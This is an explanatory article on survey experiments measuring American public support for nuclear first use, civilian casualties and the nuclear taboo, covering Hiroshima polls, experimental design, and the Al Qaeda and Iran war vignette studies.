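# Public opinion survey experiments on nuclear use and retaliation

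## What nuclear survey experiments measure

In survey experiments on nuclear use, researchers randomly assign members of the public to groups, give each group a different version of a story about an imagined war, and compare what the groups want their government to do. Political scientists and psychologists have run them regularly since 2013, when Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment on whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as off limits.

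Researchers use hypothetical wars in these experiments because they have almost no real cases of nuclear use to study. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, against Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and Nagasaki three days later. For a long time, the closest thing to evidence about public attitudes came from asking people what they thought of those two attacks.

### The Hiroshima and Nagasaki polls

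Soon after the bombings, Gallup asked: "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Of those asked, 85% approved and 10% disapproved. An undated Gallup article places the interviews about two weeks after the bombings and attributes the high approval to Japan's surrender, which the emperor had just announced. But the table in Gallup (2005) and *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kafura 2020) both date the interviews to August 10–15. If those dates are right, most people answered before the war ended.

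Two other polls that year offered a choice of actions. In September the National Opinion Research Center asked people what they would have done themselves. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) reports that 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities in general, 26% would have dropped the bomb where nobody lived and 4% would not have used it. Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) reports that in a Roper poll in November, 53.5% backed the two bombs as dropped and 22.7% wished the country had quickly used many more. Only 13.8% in that poll wanted a bomb on an unpopulated area first, about half the September share, so the options offered mattered a good deal even in 1945.

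Gallup asked again in 1990, with a longer question that reminded people of the bombings and asked them to judge "looking back". Other pollsters worded the question differently. A Detroit Free Press survey in 1991 asked whether the attacks were a justified means of ending the war. An AP-Ipsos poll reported in The Washington Times (2005) measured approval. Quinnipiac University asked voters in 2009 whether the country did the right thing, as CBS News reported in *WWII Atom Bombs "Right Thing to Do"*. Rasmussen Reports used "good decision" in its headline, *58% Say Bombing Hiroshima, Nagasaki Was Good Decision* (2012). YouGov (2015) and YouGov (2016) asked about the "right decision", and YouGov (2020) asked about a decision that was "right or wrong". Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2015) and the most recent poll, by Pew Research Center (2025), both used "justified".

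| Date | Pollster | Answers on offer | For (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) | For, among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1945 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89 |
| Jul 1990 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| 1991 | Detroit Free Press, in Pew Research Center | justified / unjustified | 63 | 29 | not given | 68 |
| Nov 1991 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
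| Dec 1994 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 55 | 39 | 6 | 59 |
| Jul 1995 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 59 | 35 | 6 | 63 |
| Mar 2005 | AP-Ipsos, in The Washington Times | approve / disapprove | 47 | 45 | not given | 51 |
| Jul 2005 | Gallup | approve / disapprove | 57 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
| 2009 | Quinnipiac, in CBS News | right thing / wrong | 61 | 22 | 16 | 73 |
| 2012 | Rasmussen Reports | good / bad decision | 58 | 19 | 23 | 75 |
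| Feb 2015 | Pew Research Center | justified / not justified | 56 | 34 | 10 | 62 |
| Jul 2015 | YouGov | right / wrong decision | 46 | 29 | 26 | 61 |
| May 2016 | YouGov | right / wrong decision | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64 |
| Aug 2020 | YouGov | right / wrong | 39 | 33 | 28 | 54 |
| Jun 2025 | Pew Research Center | justified / not justified | 35 | 31 | 33 | 53 |

Approval of the bombing fell from 85% to 35% in the raw figures, but these overstate the change. In 2015 Pew and YouGov were ten points apart, and nearly all of that gap disappears in the last column, which leaves out people who gave no opinion. YouGov listed "not sure" as an answer, while Pew's telephone interviewers did not. By 2025 Pew had added "not sure" too, and a third of respondents chose it. Leaving those people out also distorts the results, since they differ from the rest. In Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have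 mixed views* (2025), 43% of women were unsure against 22% of men, and women who did take a side leaned against the bombing. The last column therefore probably overstates approval a little. Whether or not those without an opinion are counted, most of the decline had happened by 1990, and the later movement is uneven.

Some scholars have taken the decline as evidence of a nuclear taboo, a belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the costs and benefits, but there are good reasons to doubt that a poll about 1945 can show this. Japan is now a close ally and wartime anger has faded, as The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) notes, so respondents may be expressing a view of Japan. The polls also leave out the choice Truman faced. In Stanford's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Sagan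 and Valentino complain that no poll had made people choose between killing Japanese civilians and losing many American soldiers in an invasion. Answers change when the question comes even slightly closer to that choice. In 1995, when 59% approved of the bombing, Gallup also asked people what they would have ordered themselves, and only 44% would have dropped the bombs.

The most direct test is Sagan and Sinclair's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2024), which repeated the 1945 Roper question with 2,000 Americans and then asked follow-up questions. At first, 36.7% answered that the United States should not have used atomic bombs at all, up from under 5% in 1945. Sagan and Sinclair reminded this group that Japan had refused to surrender and asked what the country should do next. In response, 45.8% chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government,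 19% switched to dropping a bomb on an unpopulated area, and 10.5% wanted to keep bombing cities with ordinary explosives. Of all respondents, 41.3% ended up willing to use a nuclear bomb on at least one city, and more than a quarter did not know what they wanted.

Sagan and Sinclair conclude that opposition to the bombing is shallow. They are probably right about many of the opponents, some of whom gave as their reason that they wanted to stay out of other countries' business, which has little to do with nuclear weapons. But the follow-up questions that Sagan and Sinclair describe went to people who had rejected the bombing or preferred a milder version of it. Nobody pressed the supporters in the same way, for instance by describing the dead, so the design could mostly reveal shifts toward support.

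### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, the researcher writes a vignette, a short invented news story or scenario, in two or more versions that differ in one detail. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to one version. All respondents then answer the same outcome question, such as whether they would prefer a nuclear strike or a ground war. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect.

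Random assignment makes the comparison fair. With enough people, each group will contain about the same mix of ages, party loyalties and temperaments, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the difference in wording. The outcome question also matters. Some researchers ask which option a respondent prefers, while others ask whether the respondent would approve of a leader who chose it.

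*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,957 American adults read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States expects to win. The scenario comes from Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000 or went unmentioned, and a nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Each of the fourteen versions had roughly 200 to 245 readers, who then chose between the strike and the ground war. The researchers added the versions that did not mention American deaths in October 2024, about a month after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between the earlier and later versions. Changes in the news or the pool of respondents during that month could affect the comparison.

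The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 400 people read that a nuclear strike would spare 10,000 soldiers, and another 400 read that it would spare 1,000. In the first group 50% support the strike, in the second 40%. The treatment effect is 10 percentage points. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ 0.069,

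or about 7 points. The true effect plausibly lies somewhere between 3 and 17 points, and since that range does not include zero, the researcher can be fairly confident that the number of soldiers made a difference. With 100 people in each group the margin would be about 14 points, and the same 10-point gap could easily be luck. For two groups of 200, like the smaller ones in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the margin is close to 10 points when support is near half. A pattern across many versions is therefore more convincing than any single pair.

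An effect of 10 percentage points is an average, so it might mean that 10% of people changed their minds in the same direction, or that 30% moved one way and 20% the other.

Random assignment can show how much a change in the scenario shifts support for a nuclear strike, for example that sparing more soldiers raises support by 10 points in the sample. Much of the argument over these experiments is about the level of support, which is easy to confuse with the size of the difference. Random assignment does not support a claim such as "half of Americans would back a strike", which depends on who answered and on whether people reading a story at home answer as they would in a real war.

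### Comparing people with others or with themselves

The invented example uses a between-subjects design, in which each person reads one version and researchers compare answers from different people. In a within-subjects design, the same people answer under more than one version, and researchers look at how their answers change. This usually needs fewer people because each respondent serves as their own comparison, but respondents can see what is varying and may try to look consistent or guess what the researcher wants.

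*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* combines the two designs. After their first choice, all respondents learned of a revised plan with two possible targets, one where a strike would kill 100,000 civilians and one where it would kill 2 million, and chose again between these strikes and the ground war. The researchers predicted that the smaller strike would gain support because it looks better beside the larger one. A within-subjects design makes sense here because they wanted to study that side-by-side comparison. But no group answered the first question twice, so some of any change could come from being asked again.

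Surveys that are not experiments can also use random assignment. In 2025 Pew Research Center randomly split its panel between two forms and asked only one half (2,514 people) the Hiroshima question. The other half answered different questions about nuclear weapons, so there is no treatment effect to calculate.

### Who answers

Pew recruits its panel by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult some chance of selection. It then weights the answers to match the population. YouGov draws on a panel of paid volunteers. For a July 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) picked 1,559 of them to resemble a random sample from a large government survey, and weighted the results by age, race, education, past vote and other characteristics. Many academic experiments use cheaper pools of paid volunteers with looser matching.

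*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recruited 2,957 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The researchers asked for equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. The resulting sample was 3.3% independent, whereas in Pew's 2025 survey 29% of adults called themselves independents and 14% something else. About 85% of the sample had at least some college education. Such a sample can give a good estimate of a treatment effect if the detail that varies affects people missing from the sample in roughly the same way, but it is a poor guide to the share of the country that would support a strike.

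Respondents know the war is invented, and no sampling method fixes that. Sagan and Valentino concede that a thought experiment cannot reproduce the urgency and emotion of 1945. They argue that this makes their test conservative, since real anger would raise support for nuclear use. That may be so, but respondents also face no risk of nuclear escalation when they answer, and real fear could lower support.

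Sagan and Valentino's interviews date from 2015 and those for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* from 2024, but the United States has been at war with Iran since February 28, 2026. Anyone who reads the same Iran vignette today will have a real war in mind. *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (Sanders and Catalini 2026) reports that by late July about two-thirds of American adults thought the war had not been worthwhile.

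### Terms

A few terms recur throughout the research:

- First use is using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them. The attack on Hiroshima was first use.
- Nuclear retaliation is using them in answer to an enemy's nuclear attack. If North Korea destroyed a US base with a warhead and the United States fired one back, the American strike would be retaliation.
- A limited nuclear strike uses one or a few weapons while the attacker holds back most of its arsenal, as when a country with thousands of warheads fires one at an airfield.
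- A demonstration strike is a nuclear explosion meant to frighten an opponent into yielding, in a place where it kills few people or none. A warhead that explodes over empty sea off the opponent's coast would count.
- A concession, or accommodation, is giving an attacker some or all of what it demands, for example by withdrawing troops from a disputed island after such an explosion.

These can overlap, since a demonstration strike may also be a first use and is nearly always limited. Byun and Carson describe how Americans debated a "noncombat demonstration" before August 1945. Officials rejected the idea, partly because they feared that the bomb would fail to explode and that the failure would stiffen Japanese resistance. Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes a group of scientific advisers who could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

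The experiments provide evidence on when ordinary people would support first use, how many foreign civilian deaths they would accept, and what they would want after a nuclear attack on their own side. It is harder to tell whether publics would press their leaders to retaliate or to concede after a demonstration strike, and whether this would change if the attacker were an AI that no government controls. No known experiment has asked respondents about that last case, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments about human enemies.

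## Whether Americans treat nuclear use as forbidden

Countries built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the first seven decades of the atomic age, but no country has used one in war since 1945 (Battistelli and Farruggia 2025, *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*). The most common explanation is deterrence, meaning that governments hold back because they fear nuclear retaliation from the enemy or its ally.

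The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999 that fear of retaliation does not fully explain nuclear restraint, since leaders also held back when they saw a military advantage in nuclear use and had little retaliation to fear. One case is the Korean War. Goddard and Larkin (2025) recount in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay on the research, that many officials in the Eisenhower administration thought atomic weapons could stop the counteroffensive by China, which had none at the time. Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower decided against using them largely out of concern about how people at home and abroad would react. She attributes that reaction to a nuclear taboo.

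### Taboo, tradition and aversion

Tannenwald wrote in 2005 that people had come to see nuclear weapons as "abhorrent and unacceptable weapons of mass destruction, with a taboo on their use" (quoted in Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026, *Too brutal for war*). In the ideal case, people who hold a strict taboo never think to weigh the forbidden act against its benefits. The political scientist Harald Müller argues that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo. A taboo need not depend on how much harm a weapon does. After the First World War, defenders of chemical weapons argued that gas killed fewer people than high explosives, but gas still seemed illegitimate, partly because people associated it with poison.

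The political scientists Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul prefer to speak of a tradition of non-use. In their view, governments habitually treat nuclear weapons as different and understand that breaking the habit would have serious effects. People can respect such a tradition for entirely practical reasons. Ordinary aversion is weaker still. Someone who feels it dislikes the idea of a nuclear strike, but a large enough military advantage, or enough lives saved, will outweigh the dislike.

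To see how one might tell these apart, suppose that a nuclear strike would destroy its target with probability *p*ₙ and a conventional strike with probability *p*꜀. Let *a* be the chance of success that a person would give up to avoid using a nuclear weapon. That person prefers the nuclear strike when

*p*ₙ − *p*꜀ > *a*.

For someone with an ordinary aversion, *a* is a modest number, perhaps 10 or 30 percentage points, so more people will switch to the nuclear strike as its relative effectiveness increases. For someone with a strict taboo, no advantage is large enough, so support for the nuclear strike stays flat. A tradition is harder to detect this way, because people who follow it for practical reasons will also switch at some point. But the reasons they give should include the precedent that a strike would set.

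### The Al Qaeda experiment

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans treat nuclear use as forbidden. YouGov recruited several hundred American adults to resemble the voting-age population. They read a mock news article in which Al Qaeda is building a nuclear weapon at a base in Syria, and the US military can destroy the base with either a conventional or a nuclear strike. In the article, both strikes would kill about the same number of Syrian civilians, so the death tolls gave respondents no humanitarian reason to prefer either one.

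The researchers set the conventional strike's chance of success at 90%, 70% or 45%, depending on the version. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance. Respondents then said which strike they would prefer, and whether they would approve if the United States had already carried out the nuclear strike.

| Chance of success, nuclear / conventional | Prefer the nuclear strike | Approve if it has already happened |
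|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 19% | about half |
| 90% / 70% | 39% | 56% |
| 90% / 45% | 51% | 77% |

The approval figure in the middle row comes from Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms and Love the Bomb*.

Preference for the nuclear strike rose by 32 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. Even with only 150 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because random assignment makes the groups comparable, one can treat their answers as coming from one population. On that reading, about 19% of Americans would choose the nuclear strike with no advantage, about 20% more would switch for an advantage of 20 points, and a further 12% would switch for an advantage of 45. The remaining 49% would still prefer a conventional strike that fails more often than not.

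That last group is large and is the experiment's best evidence for a taboo, but answers to the approval question weaken that evidence. Many people who would not have chosen the nuclear strike themselves approved of the president ordering it, and when its advantage was largest only 23% did not approve. Someone who thinks an act is wrong whatever its benefits should also condemn it afterwards. Some of the approval may be deference to a president in a crisis, or relief that the attack worked. Even so, about half approved of a nuclear strike that had no advantage over a conventional one, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that nuclear use is unthinkable.

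In the study by Press and colleagues, opponents seem to have objected mainly because they feared that if the United States set a precedent by using a nuclear weapon, other countries might later use one against Americans or their allies. Because this objection is about consequences, it fits a tradition much better than a taboo. Sagan and Valentino's later work supports the same conclusion. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford research center where Sagan works, most anti-nuclear messages lost their effect once people heard counterarguments, but the argument about precedent continued to lower support.

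Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and that its preferences depend largely on military usefulness. Goddard and Larkin quote their conclusion that norms "create only weak constraints on behavior".

A single scenario is enough to refute the claim that most Americans reject nuclear use under all circumstances, but it cannot establish how much support there would be in general. This scenario is unusually favorable to a nuclear strike because the enemy is a terrorist group about to get a nuclear weapon, and the nuclear option kills no more civilians than the alternative. Critics have called scenarios like this "tough tests" of the taboo. Sagan and Valentino reply that they are realistic, since a taboo matters most when leaders are tempted to break it. That is a fair defense of using them to test the strict taboo, but it does not make the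 51% a forecast of general support.

### Varying the advantages and the disadvantages together

Press and colleagues varied only the military advantage, and other researchers varied only the drawbacks. In *Public Opinion and Nuclear Use*, Tyler Bowen, Michael Goldfien and Matthew Graham (2023) suspected that this was why earlier studies had produced such different results. They ran a factorial experiment, which randomizes two or more features of the story independently. The simplest version has two features with two values each, which makes four stories, each read by a different group.

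This design can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making a nuclear strike more effective raises support from 20% to 50% when the strike has few drawbacks, but only from 10% to 15% when the drawbacks are severe. The effect of effectiveness is 30 points in the first case and 5 in the second, and the interaction is the difference, 25 points. Two researchers who each studied only one of these cases would reach opposite conclusions from correctly run experiments, one that the public is permissive and the other that it is rigidly opposed.

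Bowen, Goldfien and Graham found that how far military advantages persuade people depends on the strategic and moral disadvantages. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge options that differ in several randomly chosen features at once, and limited it to the most plausible comparisons between nuclear and conventional strikes. The results probably explain much of the 32-point rise in the Al Qaeda experiment, where the article described no extra civilian deaths from the nuclear strike that readers could weigh against its effectiveness. They are evidence against a strict taboo, since people who held one would ignore the military advantage in every version, and also against the idea that Americans care only about whether a weapon works.

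### Civilians, law and the weapon itself

If drawbacks matter this much, the next question is whether people object to nuclear weapons as such or to the number of civilians they kill. The first objection reflects the nuclear taboo, and the second reflects noncombatant immunity, the principle that civilians must not be deliberately attacked. Someone who cares only about civilian deaths should not object to a nuclear strike on an empty stretch of desert.

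Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found in 2020 that norms against targeting civilians restrain Americans significantly, and more than the earlier experiments had suggested. According to Goddard and Larkin, Carpenter and Montgomery reran Sagan and Valentino's Iran war experiment, adding questions about what respondents knew of ethical norms and international law and varying the framing to measure the force of moral arguments. Their result contradicts the 2013 finding less directly than it might appear to, because they gave people a reason to think about norms before answering, while Press and colleagues measured responses without one. A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would face opponents who brought up the law, so both situations are realistic.

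Allison and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the weapon itself. In January 2023 they ran a conjoint experiment on 1,046 American adults, randomly varying a strike's expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type. Casualties had the largest influence on support. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favored strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. Effectiveness also mattered. With casualties and effectiveness held constant, respondents still clearly ranked the weapons, liking cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often backed a strike with a weapon they preferred over a more effective or less deadly strike with a weapon they disliked.

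So some Americans will accept a worse outcome to avoid a nuclear weapon, as the middle row of Press and colleagues' results had suggested. Allison and colleagues explain this as a mental shortcut in which the type of weapon triggers a moral reaction. The result may also reflect a problem with the design. Respondents who read that a nuclear strike would kill 100 people may not believe it, and may factor in fallout, fire and the risk of a wider war, so they may not be comparing strikes they see as equally deadly. Such doubts would be sensible, since Goddard and Larkin note that radiation and fire from a strike on even a remote military target could kill many people unpredictably. The timing may have mattered as well, because Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine and 69% of Americans had reported anxiety about nuclear war a month earlier. Which weapon ranks last is also unsettled,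 since an earlier study by Michal Smetana and colleagues found more aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones.

Accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons make the difference between these objections matter in practice. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and lands within about 120 to 200 meters of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five meters. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that a strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but might kill as few as 700 with accurate low-yield weapons. Such weapons could remove much of Americans' objection if it is mainly to civilian deaths, but a good deal would remain if they object to nuclear weapons as such, as Allison and colleagues' ranking suggests they partly do.

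### A taboo with exceptions

Carpenter and Montgomery also reply that a taboo can be conditional. Most people believe that killing is forbidden but still allow it in self-defense. Similarly, someone might hold a real taboo against nuclear use but make an exception when the country's survival is at stake. Goddard and Larkin point out that respondents in survey experiments do justify their support for nuclear strikes as self-defense. The Al Qaeda story, in which terrorists are about to acquire a nuclear weapon, makes that justification easy.

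A taboo with enough exceptions is hard to distinguish from aversion. Under either, support for a nuclear strike should increase when the conventional strike is likely to fail, so the rise from 19% to 51% fits both. The top row of the table is more useful because the conventional strike there was as likely to succeed as the nuclear one. Someone with a conditional taboo had no reason to make an exception and should have disapproved of the nuclear strike. About half of respondents approved anyway, so a conditional taboo may describe some of the other half but not the public as a whole.

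### Why polls and experiments disagree

Ordinary surveys often give a very different impression. UMass Amherst reports that 83% of 1,500 Americans surveyed by its Human Security Lab said another nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legally permissible. More than half also wanted stricter conditions for any nuclear launch than US policy now sets.

Battistelli and Farruggia argue that the two methods measure different things. Ordinary surveys capture opinions, which are considered and abstract. Experiments put people in a frightening situation and capture attitudes, which are more emotional and closer to action. On this account neither method is wrong, but it does not explain which part of the situation changes people's answers. It could be the threat, the numbers or the military's apparent endorsement. Battistelli and Farruggia object to a later version of the Al Qaeda story,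 whose headline read that, according to the Joint Chiefs, a nuclear airstrike would double the chances of success. That headline gives readers both a figure and something close to a recommendation from the country's top generals.

The UMass Amherst question was about whether the law should permit strikes on populated areas, so someone could consistently answer "never" and still support a strike on a remote laboratory.

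People who say nuclear use is always wrong can have different reasons for saying so. Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025, and 81% agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. When asked why, 51% of this group pointed to the harm to civilians, 15% feared retaliation, 12% called nuclear weapons immoral, 8% feared setting a precedent, 8% pointed to the harm to the environment, and 6% cited international law. If immorality and international law count as objections of principle, 18% of the group, or about 15% of all respondents, objected on principle.

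This probably understates the number who object on principle. Battistelli and Farruggia classify harm to civilians as a concern about consequences, but "it kills innocent people" is also a natural way to express a moral rule, and the people who gave this answer had just agreed that nuclear use is always wrong. Still, the answers show that a large majority can reject nuclear use in general even when most of them do not object to the weapon itself.

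### A taboo among leaders

Defenders of the taboo can also accept all these results and argue that their theory was never mainly about the public. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a taboo could restrain leaders either because they come to believe in it themselves or because they expect others to punish them for breaking it. *Greater Goods* (2020), a study of morality and nuclear attitudes, makes clear that only part of the theory depends on the public having absorbed the norm. Leaders could share a taboo that most voters do not, just as doctors follow professional rules their patients have never heard of.

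Some historical evidence supports this. During the Korean War, one American official warned that even if atomic and conventional bombing achieved the same military results, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". Players in Cold War wargames also worried about looking like warmongers. The political scientist Mark Bell argues that there is significant historical evidence of moral considerations in cases where leaders might have been expected to consider or use nuclear weapons.

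American officials debated using nuclear weapons during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and to some extent even before the Gulf War of 1991, so nuclear use was not unthinkable to them. It is also hard to determine any individual's motives. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine a situation in which he would recommend a nuclear first strike. His reason was that such a strike would probably end civilization, so his position, though it sounds like a taboo, rested on fear of the consequences.

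Leaders could also be wrong about how the public would react. A president who expects outrage may hold back from a nuclear strike even if the public would not have been outraged. His restraint might not last if his advisers showed him how many respondents approved of a strike in the Al Qaeda experiment.

Goddard and Larkin think both sides have been asking too static a question. Researchers increasingly treat norms as things people argue about rather than as fixed rules that are either strong or weak. In 1949, the US Air Force and Navy appealed to competing norms of protecting civilians and retaliating in self-defense when they fought over nuclear strategy in the Revolt of the Admirals. In the 1980s, the Nuclear Freeze movement used vivid descriptions of nuclear war to make Ronald Reagan's strategy look immoral. Most survey experiments leave out this kind of public argument. A respondent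 reads one article alone and answers a few minutes later, without hearing religious leaders, politicians or generals try to change their mind. The experiments therefore measure Americans' initial views, which public argument could shift in either direction.

### Which taboo claim survives

The evidence refutes the claim that most Americans regard nuclear use as wrong whatever the costs and benefits. Too many changed their answer when the odds of success changed, and too many approved of a nuclear strike that had no advantage. A minority may hold this strict taboo. In the Al Qaeda scenario, the 23% who did not approve in the version most favorable to nuclear use are a rough upper limit, since some of them will have had practical objections.

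A weaker claim still holds and has gained support since 2013. Most Americans prefer conventional weapons when they work equally well, and some will give up effectiveness or accept more deaths to avoid a nuclear strike. This aversion can be outweighed, depending on what else is at stake. Whether leaders hold a taboo of their own remains open, because surveys of the public were not designed to test it.

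## Accepting foreign civilian deaths to save soldiers

In the Al Qaeda experiment, the nuclear strike killed no more civilians than the conventional one, so respondents never had to decide how many foreign lives an American advantage was worth. They would have to decide that if the target were a city. Researchers have mostly studied this choice using a scenario about a war with Iran that Sagan and Valentino wrote for a July 2015 survey. Other teams have since reused the scenario with different details.

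### The Iran war scenario

Sagan and Valentino wanted to put Truman's choice to Americans without mentioning Japan. Respondents read a mock Associated Press article in which Iran breaks its nuclear agreement and the United States responds with sanctions. Iranian jets then attack an American aircraft carrier in the Persian Gulf, killing as many Americans as Japan killed at Pearl Harbor. Washington Monthly notes that respondents are not told of this parallel. Congress unanimously declares war, Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally, and the president orders an invasion to overthrow its government. By the time respondents have to choose, 10,000 American soldiers have died and the fighting has stalled.

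In the story, the president can either keep fighting toward Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering. The bombing is meant to kill civilians, according to The National Interest's summary. Each respondent read one of three versions of the strike.

| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Prefer the strike to the ground war | Approve if the president orders it |
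|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | a majority | about 60% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | almost half | 59% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | a majority | about 60% |

Approval was about the same for a nuclear bomb as for conventional bombs, and about the same for 2 million Iranian deaths as for 100,000. At the higher death toll, respondents who approved were accepting 100 Iranian deaths for each American soldier saved. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he was not surprised that Americans valued their own troops more than foreign civilians, but that he found the extent of it "very disturbing".

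Sagan and Valentino conclude that a majority of Americans put protecting soldiers and winning the war first, even if that means killing millions of foreign civilians. A majority did approve of the strike that would kill 2 million, but slightly fewer than half would have chosen it themselves. As in the Al Qaeda experiment, some people will back a president's decision that they would not have made.

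In another version, the war could end with a diplomatic agreement that let Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, stay on as a spiritual leader, much as Japan's emperor stayed on after 1945. More than 40% of respondents still preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. A majority had preferred the same strike to a ground war, so the agreement did win some people over. A War on the Rocks article attributes the remaining support to a desire for vengeance, because a nuclear strike was no longer needed to end the war. That is probably part of the explanation, but the agreement also gave up the war's stated aim, and some respondents may have doubted that Iran would keep its word.

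Supporters of the strike mostly blamed Iranians for the deaths it would cause. Among these supporters, 84% held Iran's leaders morally responsible because Iran had started the war. Almost 70% agreed that the civilians shared some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government.

### What the two options leave out

Respondents in the main versions could choose only between a bloody invasion and the destruction of a city. When Carpenter and Montgomery reran the experiment, they also asked people to say in their own words what the country should do. According to UMass Amherst, most rejected both options and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets. Many could not believe that anyone would propose attacking a civilian city and called the idea un-American. In an article reprinted by Iran Daily, members of the research team say that support for the strike fell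 dramatically when they changed the question's format even slightly.

This weakens the claim that most Americans want to bomb cities in such a war. A forced choice is a reasonable way to find out which of two things people value more, but a poor way to find out what they would ask for. The claim that Americans would go along with the bombing is weakened less, because a president who had decided on a strike would also give the public few options or none.

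The story also leaves out how many Iranians would die in the ground war, giving only American deaths for the invasion and Iranian deaths for the strike. Respondents who assume that months of fighting would kill hundreds of thousands of Iranians could choose the smaller strike because they think it would kill fewer people. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, several people who chose a strike killing 100,000 wrote that it would minimize deaths on both sides. Some of the support that looks like indifference to Iranian lives may therefore come from an assumption that the invasion would kill more people.

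### Varying the number of soldiers at risk

The 2015 survey always put 20,000 soldiers at risk, so it could not show how much that number mattered. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026, varied the number. In the version that left out troop deaths, continuing the war would cause political tension and public opposition at home. The alternative to continuing the war was one of the two nuclear strikes on Mashhad from the 2015 survey, which would reduce further American deaths to zero.

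The percentages below come from the counts in the study's supplementary tables.

| Projected American deaths in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support for the smaller strike rises with each increase in American deaths, while support for the larger one stops rising at 20,000. Up to 8,000 deaths, the gap in support could be due to chance, with about 200 people in each group. At 40,000, the gap is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

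This is more evidence against a strict taboo. It also shows that the 2015 result depended heavily on the number of soldiers at risk. When that number was 1,000, three-quarters of respondents chose the ground war over either strike.

Respondents also rated the strength of their preference as slight, moderate or strong. At 40,000 deaths, where opinion on the smaller strike split evenly, 15% strongly preferred the strike and 18% strongly preferred the ground war. The largest group of strike supporters, 21% of the sample, preferred it only slightly. Their views could probably shift in either direction during a real debate.

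The researchers have focused most on the row for 100 deaths, where more than a fifth of respondents would kill 100,000 people, or 2 million, to save 100 soldiers. They treat this as a sign that even small losses of one's own troops can overwhelm concern for foreign civilians. But the story that respondents read, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* prints in full, also says that Iran sank the USS Theodore Roosevelt and killed 2,403 sailors, that American troops "continue to suffer heavy losses", and that taking Tehran would require heavy fighting. Respondents might have doubted that only 100 more soldiers would die, or wanted revenge for the sailors, so saving 100 soldiers may not be the only reason for their answers.

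### Comparing 2015 with 2024

The 2015 and 2024 surveys can be compared in the scenario with 20,000 soldiers at risk. In 2015 a majority preferred the smaller nuclear strike, and almost half preferred the larger one. In 2024, 46% preferred the smaller strike and 36% the larger one. This is weak evidence that Americans became more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

YouGov matched the 2015 respondents to the national population, while the Prolific volunteers of 2024 were unusually well educated. In earlier studies with this scenario, people with less education were more likely to choose the strike, so a highly educated sample should show lower support even if national opinion has not changed. The 2024 sample also had too few independents, which could raise support.

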